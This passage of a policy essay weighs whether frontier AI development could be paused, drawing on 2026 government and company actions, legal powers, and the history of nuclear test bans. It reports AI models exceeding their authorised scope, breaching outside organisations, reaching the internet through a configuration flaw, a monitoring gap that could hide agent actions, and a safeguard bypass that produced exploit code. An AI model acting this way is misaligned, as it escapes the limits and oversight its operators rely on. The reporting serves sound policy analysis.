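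Wide ownership might also make some investors more cautious. A pension fund that owns a little of everything would lose far more from a catastrophe than it could gain from one AI company, while a founder with most of his wealth in that company might take the risk. The effect would depend on who held the votes, and Bostrom's example includes a class of founder shares with a thousand votes each.

Bostrom's paper also weakens the argument that a pause requires a state project. The government could license a single private company to develop AGI and merge its competitors into it. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several, but a licensed monopoly would be as free of domestic rivals as a merged state project. It would still have shareholders, though, so a short pause would probably be much easier than a long halt.

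Bostrom also suggests unusual protections against seizure, such as American data centres that run only while enough other countries keep sending them cryptographically signed messages. He intends this to deter the US government from taking over the companies, but the same countries could also stop sending the messages if they became frightened of what the companies were building.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes any government ownership. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright takeover, and the "soft" kind, meaning public stakes or profit-sharing, because officials would end up deciding which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He thinks competition is how an economy finds out what works. If the public needs a share of AI's profits or protection from its harms, he would use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

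Under Thierer's approach, regulators would have no shares or project of their own to defend. But the private lobby would remain as large as it is now. Thierer also isn't trying to make AI easier to halt, and he counts calls for a global ban on AI development among the "extreme" proposals of recent years.

Ackerman and Thierer want opposite things, but neither would accept the deals that Trump and Altman have discussed, in which the government takes a small stake and the companies stay in charge. Those deals would be especially bad for someone who wants to keep a long halt possible, because the private lobby would lose almost nothing and the Treasury would have a new reason to agree with it. A veto over training runs, written into the terms of the stake, would at least let the government block them if it changed its mind.

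## Can private AI development already be halted? The record of 2026

In June 2026 the US government used a single letter from the Commerce Department to take two of the world's most capable AI models off the market within hours. It owned no part of the company that made them, so the government can already restrain a private industry in some ways. Later in the year OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their own training, apparently without an order from anyone. But nobody stopped frontier training across the country, and the law behind the June letter probably doesn't authorize the government to do that.

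### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

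Officials tried persuasion first. One told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release "but was unsuccessful" (quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) relays an account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused.

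At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

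Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, though the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed available. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the directive.

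Anthropic complied with the government's directive and objected to it on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent and fair process for using it, based on technical facts.

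Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If correct, this is strong evidence against the directive, but it comes from the company with the most to gain. Officials have described their evidence only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

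Anthropic's technical staff began negotiating at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It would also give officials earlier access to important new models and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.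 Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. By September he was satisfied, saying "They've done what we asked" in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### What the directive left running

The directive halted access to two Anthropic models. The company could keep training new ones, and its rivals could keep training and selling theirs. The directive was similar to blocking a release, except that the public had already had access to Fable for three days.

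Even the shutdown for Americans happened only because Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality. A company that could do so could obey the same letter and keep its American customers, and every developer now has a reason to build such a check. The letter also worked because Anthropic's models run on servers that it or its cloud partners control. If a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run their own copies, which the developer cannot switch off.

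The episode did affect other companies. According to Spencer Fane, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers because the government asked it to. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary reviews in Trump's June executive order. He also said the bureau did not need the State, Defense or Energy departments to sign off on such a letter. State ownership would therefore have added very little to the government's ability to withdraw a model from the market, since the president could hardly have stopped a state project's model much faster.

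The government might have struggled to keep the models off the market for long, even though there were only two of them and the administration disliked the company that made them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Six days after the directive, members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with questions about its legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement too, because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

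### Pauses the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work in the second half of 2026.

| Company and start | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Resumed |
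| Anthropic, summer | Security concerns, after its models had breached outside organisations in tests | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Apparently over |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
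| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's public release | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks | Still on hold until January |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model earns rewards for good results.

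OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were still going on when OpenAI announced the pause, while the largest planned reinforcement-learning runs remained on hold. OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running tasks in its research clusters if they could execute code there. The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

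Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, as Anadolu Agency reported, it had revealed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's September pause stopped more of the work that matters most for safety. The model had exploited a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, OpenAI admitted in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and resumed training.

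Outsiders had limited information to judge whether that was wise. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several further weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

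Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably did little to slow development. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers had to wait a little longer, but researchers kept improving the model, and OpenAI released a more capable version less than two months later.

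Withholding releases could also mean that laboratories use their most dangerous models out of public view. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios about a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarised their accounts, found no general decision to do either. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk. That worry is justified, because a laboratory might use an unreleased model to build the next one.

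Most of these pauses followed a failure of the company's own security, when continuing would have risked more break-ins and lawsuits. Anthropic, however, delayed pretraining when nothing had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation ever. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

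A company with new shareholders and a close rival postponed its most important project by at least six weeks, which counts against the strongest claims about private capital. But smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic alone will decide when it has done enough. In the five-company calculation, every developer had to stop, but no pause in 2026 covered all of even one developer's work.

### Why the companies want a law

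Companies can withdraw a promise to pause as easily as they make one. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later it delayed pretraining anyway. Anthropic seems willing to slow down when it judges the delay acceptable, but no longer wants to be bound to do so while others continue development.

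In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Anthropic and OpenAI could each admit evaluators independently, but slowing the industry would require companies to coordinate.

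Amodei asked for federal legislation in the second part of the essay, which accompanied the November delay. He argued that only a law would make every company comply. According to UA.News, his proposal would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of models that were too dangerous.

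He also suggested a law requiring companies to wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, while he would start with 60 to 90 days in legislation, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman replied for OpenAI within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become.

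These appeals are evidence that competition keeps companies from slowing down as much as some of their leaders would like. The companies are asking for a law, not for nationalisation or a shutdown, and Amodei considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable. A legal limit on the pace of development might even suit an established company, which could afford the evaluators and would no longer have to fear a less careful rival.

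### When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits

In February, months before another part of the government issued the Fable directive, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a version of its model without the guardrails that prevent its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that when Anthropic declined, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products.

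Anthropic challenged the label in court as arbitrary and capricious. In April a federal appeals court refused to suspend the label during the case but agreed to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during an active conflict. Anthropic may have done better in another court, since a commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* (2026) mentions a federal judge's finding that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully against the company for its speech.

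The dispute complicates any comparison that assumes the government restrains companies, because Anthropic lost business to keep its limits. In a merged project, the Pentagon would not have needed to threaten a supplier. Officials could have ordered the staff to remove the guardrails, and if an employee had resigned in protest, someone else could have done the work.

The government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic also makes the June directive harder to interpret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that the government singled the company out because of that quarrel. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the directive and wrote that it showed he had been right to throw the company out of "our building". Amazon's report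 may have sincerely frightened officials, but they may still have acted more harshly because the company was Anthropic. If so, the case is weaker evidence that they would be as quick to stop a company they liked.

### What a wider halt would need

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

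He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Using that regulation to cover every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

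The weakest point is whether a user who sends a prompt to a model and gets an answer has received an export. The user never sees the model's weights or source code. Official advice issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as a service outside export control. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the law, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

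Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can "distil" a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. The regulations don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

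No court has ruled on whether the directive was lawful. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June. The company argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export-control act. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government therefore still has this power partly because it stopped using it before a judge could rule.

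Even a clear victory for the government would not have given it a general power to stop training. Export law covers what reaches foreigners, and an American company that trains a model at home with American staff isn't exporting anything. The government's strongest legal claim is probably over access to the weights themselves. Rozenshtein points out that controlling them would shut out any Anthropic employee who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Applied to every laboratory, such a rule could slow frontier training considerably, since the companies depend on foreign researchers, but the remaining staff could continue. It would also remove some of the people who work on safety.

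Other existing powers are no better suited to halting training. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. His authority to redirect computing power under the Defense Production Act depends on what counts as "national defense". The Mercatus Center explains that the term covers military and energy production, homeland security and several other activities. He could plausibly use the act to divert chips to a military project, but it would be harder to argue that a law about securing production lets him keep them idle.

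A lasting national halt would therefore need a new statute. It could require a licence to train any model above a certain threshold, perhaps measured in computing power. It would also need inspectors, penalties and a process for deciding when training could resume. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write proper standards and procedures if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Passing such a law would take longer than sending an export letter, but companies would find it harder to challenge as an improvised use of some other power.

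AI companies could still bring constitutional claims. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and less than two months after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not given him that power. An AI company would have a similar argument against a president who shut down its training without authorization from Congress.

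A property claim would be weaker against a statute. If a law limits how a company uses its data centre but does not seize it, the government often owes no compensation. Courts consider how much value the owner has lost and what it could reasonably have expected when it invested. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court decided that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A company whose chips could still run existing models would probably struggle to challenge a pause of a few months. A halt of many years would be more vulnerable to challenge, but courts would usually order the government to pay compensation rather than end the halt.

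Companies could also invoke free speech in their defence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A company could argue that a model's answers deserve similar protection. The government could defend a limit on training more easily than a ban on certain answers, because it could present the limit as regulating a dangerous process, regardless of what the model might later write. A rule that applied to all companies would also make it harder for one company to claim that officials were punishing it for its opinions.

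The director of a state project would have none of these claims, because a federal agency has no property or speech rights against the government it belongs to. She could complain to friendly legislators but generally couldn't ask a judge to keep her training run going.

For a short pause, this difference may not matter much. Anthropic had some respectable arguments in June but chose to negotiate, and the April ruling suggests that judges hesitate to overrule the government quickly when it invokes national security. Over several years, private companies would have time to get a judgment and appeal it. They could also sue an administration that wanted them to be less careful, as Anthropic did. A state project's staff would have much less protection if they refused such a demand.

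## How well the US government has stopped and policed its own programmes

The director of a state AGI project couldn't sue the government over an order to stop, but federal agencies can resist by appealing to supporters in Congress, arguing that a rule conflicts with their mission, or obeying it slowly. Public facilities seem to break everyday safety rules somewhat more often than similar private firms do. Attempts to stop an activity completely have had mixed results. The nuclear weapons laboratories and their allies held off a ban on testing for decades, while Richard Nixon ended the biological weapons programme within six months of ordering a review.

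### Can one agency police another?

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, and Patricia Rachal gave the classic pessimistic answer in 1977, in *Can the government regulate itself?* They focused on a difficulty that even an efficient agency faces when it can do its job only by changing what another agency does, whereas critics of bureaucracy mostly complained about red tape and inefficiency.

*Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) lists four obstacles, described in earlier work, to one government agency regulating another. First, a regulator usually can't cut off another agency's money. The government could threaten to stop public health insurance payments to private hospitals, but the Veterans Administration's hospitals had their own budget from Congress. Second, an agency can excuse a violation by pointing to some other public purpose. The Tennessee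 Valley Authority, whose mission was to supply cheap power, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities. Third, a regulator has no control over another agency's staff or structure, whereas the government can cancel a company's contract or take it to court. Fourth, agencies can find allies elsewhere in government.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) recounts how the TVA found such allies when it wanted to build the Tellico Dam. The agency resisted two environmental laws and lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam to protect a small fish. The next year Congress exempted the dam from the law, and the TVA completed it.

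Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They thought people who wanted more regulation might have to leave day-to-day management in private hands. By the same reasoning, someone who wants strict rules for training frontier models has a reason to keep the government from training them itself.

Koppell objected that their examples were all public bodies, so they hadn't shown that companies were any easier to control. He also doubted that the government could use some of its powers over companies in practice, since a health department that cut off a hospital's funding would defeat its own purpose. Regulators of private industry face conflicting goals too, as when the Federal Aviation Administration had to promote airlines while keeping them safe. When he compared a few published case studies, he found no dramatic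 difference between regulating public bodies and regulating companies, though the courts' role and the culture of the relationship between regulator and regulated seemed to differ.

Konisky and Teodoro made the missing comparison between public and private facilities, on a much larger scale. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. They also studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public and private facilities of these types do much the same work under the same rules. They also allowed for differences such as the facilities' size, past violations, local poverty and the state they were in.

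| What they measured | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air rules in a year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority breach of the air rules | About 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water: health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Drinking water: testing and reporting violations | 29 percent more | Yes |
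| Any sanction for breaching the air rules | About 1 percent less likely | No |
| A fine for breaching the air rules | About 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement over drinking water | 3 percent less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke some air rule in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison to all large air polluters in the federal data, the difference was no longer significant. They think those facilities were probably too varied to compare.

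Their explanation is mostly about politics. A public water utility has to persuade politicians to raise money for new equipment, while a private one can more easily pass the cost on to customers. A fine on a public agency also falls on the public that the regulator is supposed to serve, and nobody can credibly threaten to close an agency like the Navy. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky called the evidence "pretty good" but cautioned against simplistic conclusions.

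It isn't clear how much of this would apply to a secret project that resembled a weapons programme. Only 137 of the 4,329 public facilities were federal, and most of the rest belonged to local governments. An AGI project with a large federal budget would not struggle to pay for new equipment as a town might. But the widest gap between public and private facilities was in testing and reporting. Konisky and Teodoro consider this a better sign of how ownership affects compliance, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the source water, which managers can't control. Safety rules for AI would also largely require developers to test models and report the results. The study provides no evidence on whether public bodies obey an order to stop work altogether.

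### The nuclear weapons sites

The plants that made American nuclear weapons are a closer match to a state AGI project, because they were federal, secret and under pressure to produce. *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001) calls them the worst hazardous waste problem in the country. A federal group estimated in 1995 that cleaning up the government's most contaminated sites would cost $234–389 billion over 75 years, and the Energy Department's sites accounted for most of that.

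Other parts of the government had little power to change how the Energy Department behaved. Since the Reagan administration, the Justice Department has barred federal agencies from suing each other, on the theory that the president settles disputes within the executive branch. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could still issue orders and penalties under many laws, but some officials told Davies and Probst that the agency was "toothless" without the courts. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal facilities for past violations of two environmental laws. Later that year, Congress changed the one on hazardous waste.

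Congress has also protected the agencies. In 1999 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, angry about a penalty against an Army base in his state, added a clause to the defence budget that stopped the Pentagon from paying environmental penalties unless Congress specifically approved them. President Clinton said the clause troubled him, but the government needed the spending bill that contained it.

Contractors have been easier to punish than the agencies that hire them. In June 1989 FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, a federal plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for warheads. Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors could not have charged the Energy Department in the same way. If companies did the work in a state AGI project, officials could probably punish them too, though the agency might have asked for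 the conduct being punished.

Davies and Probst also give a reason to doubt that one presidential order would always be enough. Presidents can overrule agencies, but it hurts them politically each time, so they do it sparingly, and agencies sometimes resist even then. But an AGI project would probably get far more of a president's attention than toxic waste does.

Some of the evidence is more favourable. Davies and Probst found that governments seemed to comply with the drinking-water law better than private owners did, the opposite of Konisky and Teodoro's later result. The two studies used different data, and Konisky and Teodoro left out the smallest utilities. An EPA official also told Davies and Probst that 10 or 15 years earlier the Defense and Energy departments had "routinely refused" to accept that hazardous-waste rules applied to them, but that they had mostly stopped.

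That improvement came after contamination had spread beyond some sites, where states and neighbours could measure it. Skipping a safety test on a secret AI model would leave nothing for outsiders to measure, so an AGI project's inspectors would need security clearances and access to its computers from the start.

### Who kept nuclear testing going

Everyday compliance is a poor guide to whether a government can shut down a whole programme, and there are few shutdowns to study. People interested in AI tend to pick nuclear testing and biological weapons because both involved catastrophic risks. But Congress also stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971 and cancelled a giant particle collider in Texas in 1993. Considering either of these cases would make halting a federal programme look easier.

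Cases chosen this way can show that insiders sometimes resist a halt, and how they do it, but not how often they succeed. Even if three of five randomly chosen halts had lasted, the share of all halts that last could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The government's nuclear weapons programme also had no private counterpart to compare it with, so Koppell's objection to Wilson and Rachal applies here too.

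The government owned Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, and the University of California ran them under contract. Their scientists wanted to test new designs by exploding them, so for over thirty years the laboratories had a strong interest in preventing a test ban, though they were never the only opponents of one.

#### The moratorium of 1958

President Eisenhower wanted to stop nuclear tests, but his advisers were divided. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that owned the laboratories. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he fervently supported testing and played down the dangers of fallout. He and senior Pentagon officials believed the country needed tests to keep its lead over the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought a moratorium would improve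 America's image.

Eisenhower got round Strauss partly by finding other scientists to advise him. In late 1957 he appointed a science adviser, James Killian, who received a report the following year from a panel chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe. The panel, called the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing, had members from both weapons laboratories, the Pentagon and the CIA. All of them agreed with the report, though they didn't necessarily favour a ban. The report gave Eisenhower a technical assessment that didn't come from Strauss alone. A president might find it harder to get such an assessment of a merged AGI project, because the project would employ most of the experts.

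The moratorium began on 31 October 1958, after the laboratories had hurried through dozens of tests in seven weeks. In 1960, during the moratorium, Los Alamos began small experiments, with Eisenhower's approval, to check that warheads would not go off by accident. Each released less nuclear energy than a pound of ordinary explosive.

Edward Teller, who directed Livermore for most of the moratorium, campaigned against it, but it ended only when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. Opponents had more influence on the treaty of 1963, which banned tests everywhere except underground. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, President Kennedy promised an active underground programme and strong laboratories. The United States went on to conduct hundreds of underground tests.

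#### Carter and the laboratory directors

According to the National Security Archive, Pentagon officials insisted throughout the Nixon years that nuclear testing was necessary, and nobody seriously tried to revive a complete ban until Jimmy Carter became president. Carter began negotiating with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977. In June 1978 his energy secretary, James Schlesinger, brought Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to the White House. The directors told Carter that they could not be sure old warheads would keep working without occasional tests.

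Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind, and the meeting probably did matter. But Carter, who had wanted a treaty with no fixed end, had apparently already shortened the proposal to five years in May, before he met the directors. By the autumn his negotiators were proposing only three years.

Like the directors, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete test ban. In March 1977 they told the defence secretary that it was not in the country's interests, according to the *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). If Carter negotiated anyway, they wanted him to avoid a unilateral or unverified moratorium. They would have had great influence over the Senate, which had to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority.

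Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* attributes Carter's retreat to doubts about ratification, doubts among scientists, vigorous lobbying by opponents of limits on the military, and a shift in the debate from checking Soviet compliance to the reliability of American warheads. The laboratories probably contributed most to that shift. Many people outside the laboratories could judge whether seismometers would detect a Soviet test, but very few could contradict a laboratory director about whether a twenty-year-old warhead would explode. The two directors had been making their case for some time, and both had given statements the year before at hearings of the U.S. Senate (1977).

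Some former insiders contradicted them. In August 1978 Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, wrote to Carter with the physicist Richard Garwin and Carson Mark, a former head of the laboratory's theoretical division. They argued that regular inspection and rebuilding to the original designs would keep warheads reliable without nuclear tests. Mark had served on Bethe's panel twenty years earlier. Inside the government, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, who ran the arms control agency, wrote to Carter about the treaty in July 1978, a month after the directors' visit. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* presents their letter as part of the case that a ban would discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

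The talks continued after the directors' visit, and the U.S. State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* lists White House and diplomatic papers on the treaty from 1979. By then Carter was giving priority to a treaty on long-range missiles and didn't want to seek Senate approval for both at once. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December made both treaties hopeless for the time being, and Ronald Reagan decided in 1982 not to resume the talks. The directors helped to weaken the proposal, but they were not responsible for everything that happened to it.

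Carter could not easily check what the directors told him about old warheads. A president might have the same difficulty if the head of an AGI project said that safety work required another training run.

#### How Congress stopped the tests

Congress stopped nuclear testing in 1992 over the objections of President George H. W. Bush and the weapons laboratories. It attached the limits to a spending bill for energy and water projects. The limits imposed a nine-month moratorium, allowed up to 15 further tests for purposes such as safety, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. Bush signed the bill, which also contained money for the particle collider in his home state of Texas.

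The Soviet Union had announced its own moratorium before dissolving the previous year, which removed the strongest argument for new warheads. The laboratories still had their expertise and their allies in Congress, but they could no longer persuade a majority that the country needed new warheads. Congress also didn't have to pass a separate law over the president's objections, because the measure was part of a bill he otherwise wanted.

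President Clinton never used the 15 permitted tests, and in August 1995 he announced that he would seek a treaty banning even the smallest nuclear explosion. He made the halt much easier for the laboratories to accept by replacing testing with a "stockpile stewardship" programme of computer simulations, experiments and close inspection of old warheads, which cost about $4.5 billion a year. The programme paid for some of the world's fastest supercomputers and a giant laser at Livermore. Clinton also promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if the laboratories' directors told him that they could no longer vouch for an essential type of warhead.

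The directors accepted the ban on those terms. Critics thought Clinton had bought them off, and in a sense he had, but the money also paid for another way to check the warheads, which met the directors' main technical objection. This supports the idea that a constituency may care more about keeping its budget than about the activity a halt would stop.

A similar bargain with an AGI project would be riskier. Weapons designers have difficulty proving that a radically new bomb works without exploding one, but AI researchers can test many new ideas on small models, so the project could come out of a long halt with much better methods.

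#### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. A few days before the vote, the laboratory directors testified that they supported the stewardship programme, but that it would take years to prove and they could not yet guarantee that the country would never need another test. Opponents quoted this testimony. Schlesinger, who had brought earlier directors to see Carter, signed a letter against the treaty with five other former defence secretaries.

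More enthusiasm from the directors would probably not have saved the treaty, which needed 67 votes and fell 19 short. Only four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it. Many Republicans doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, and their relations with Clinton were very bad after his impeachment. The military wasn't leading the opposition this time, since the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty.

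Testing did not resume after the vote. The 1992 ban had already lapsed because India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so any president since then could have ordered a test without asking Congress to repeal the ban. In October 2025, when the United States had gone 33 years without a nuclear test explosion, Donald Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing again. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

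The government halted nuclear testing for decades, although it failed to join the agreement that would have made the halt permanent. Presidents had little reason to resume testing because the laboratories told them each year that the warheads still worked. An AGI project's staff might struggle to give a similar assurance if they thought a foreign project was pulling ahead.

### The end of the biological weapons programme

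Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme much faster, and with less resistance. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes how the Army Chemical Corps ran a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site at Dugway in Utah. By the late 1960s, the Corps had an advanced ability to spread disease among people, animals and crops.

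The programme had become an embarrassment by the time Nixon took office. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near Dugway after a nerve gas test, and members of Congress had begun asking what else the Army was doing there. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes the order for a review, dated 28 May 1969, and a presidential decision dated 25 November. That day Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

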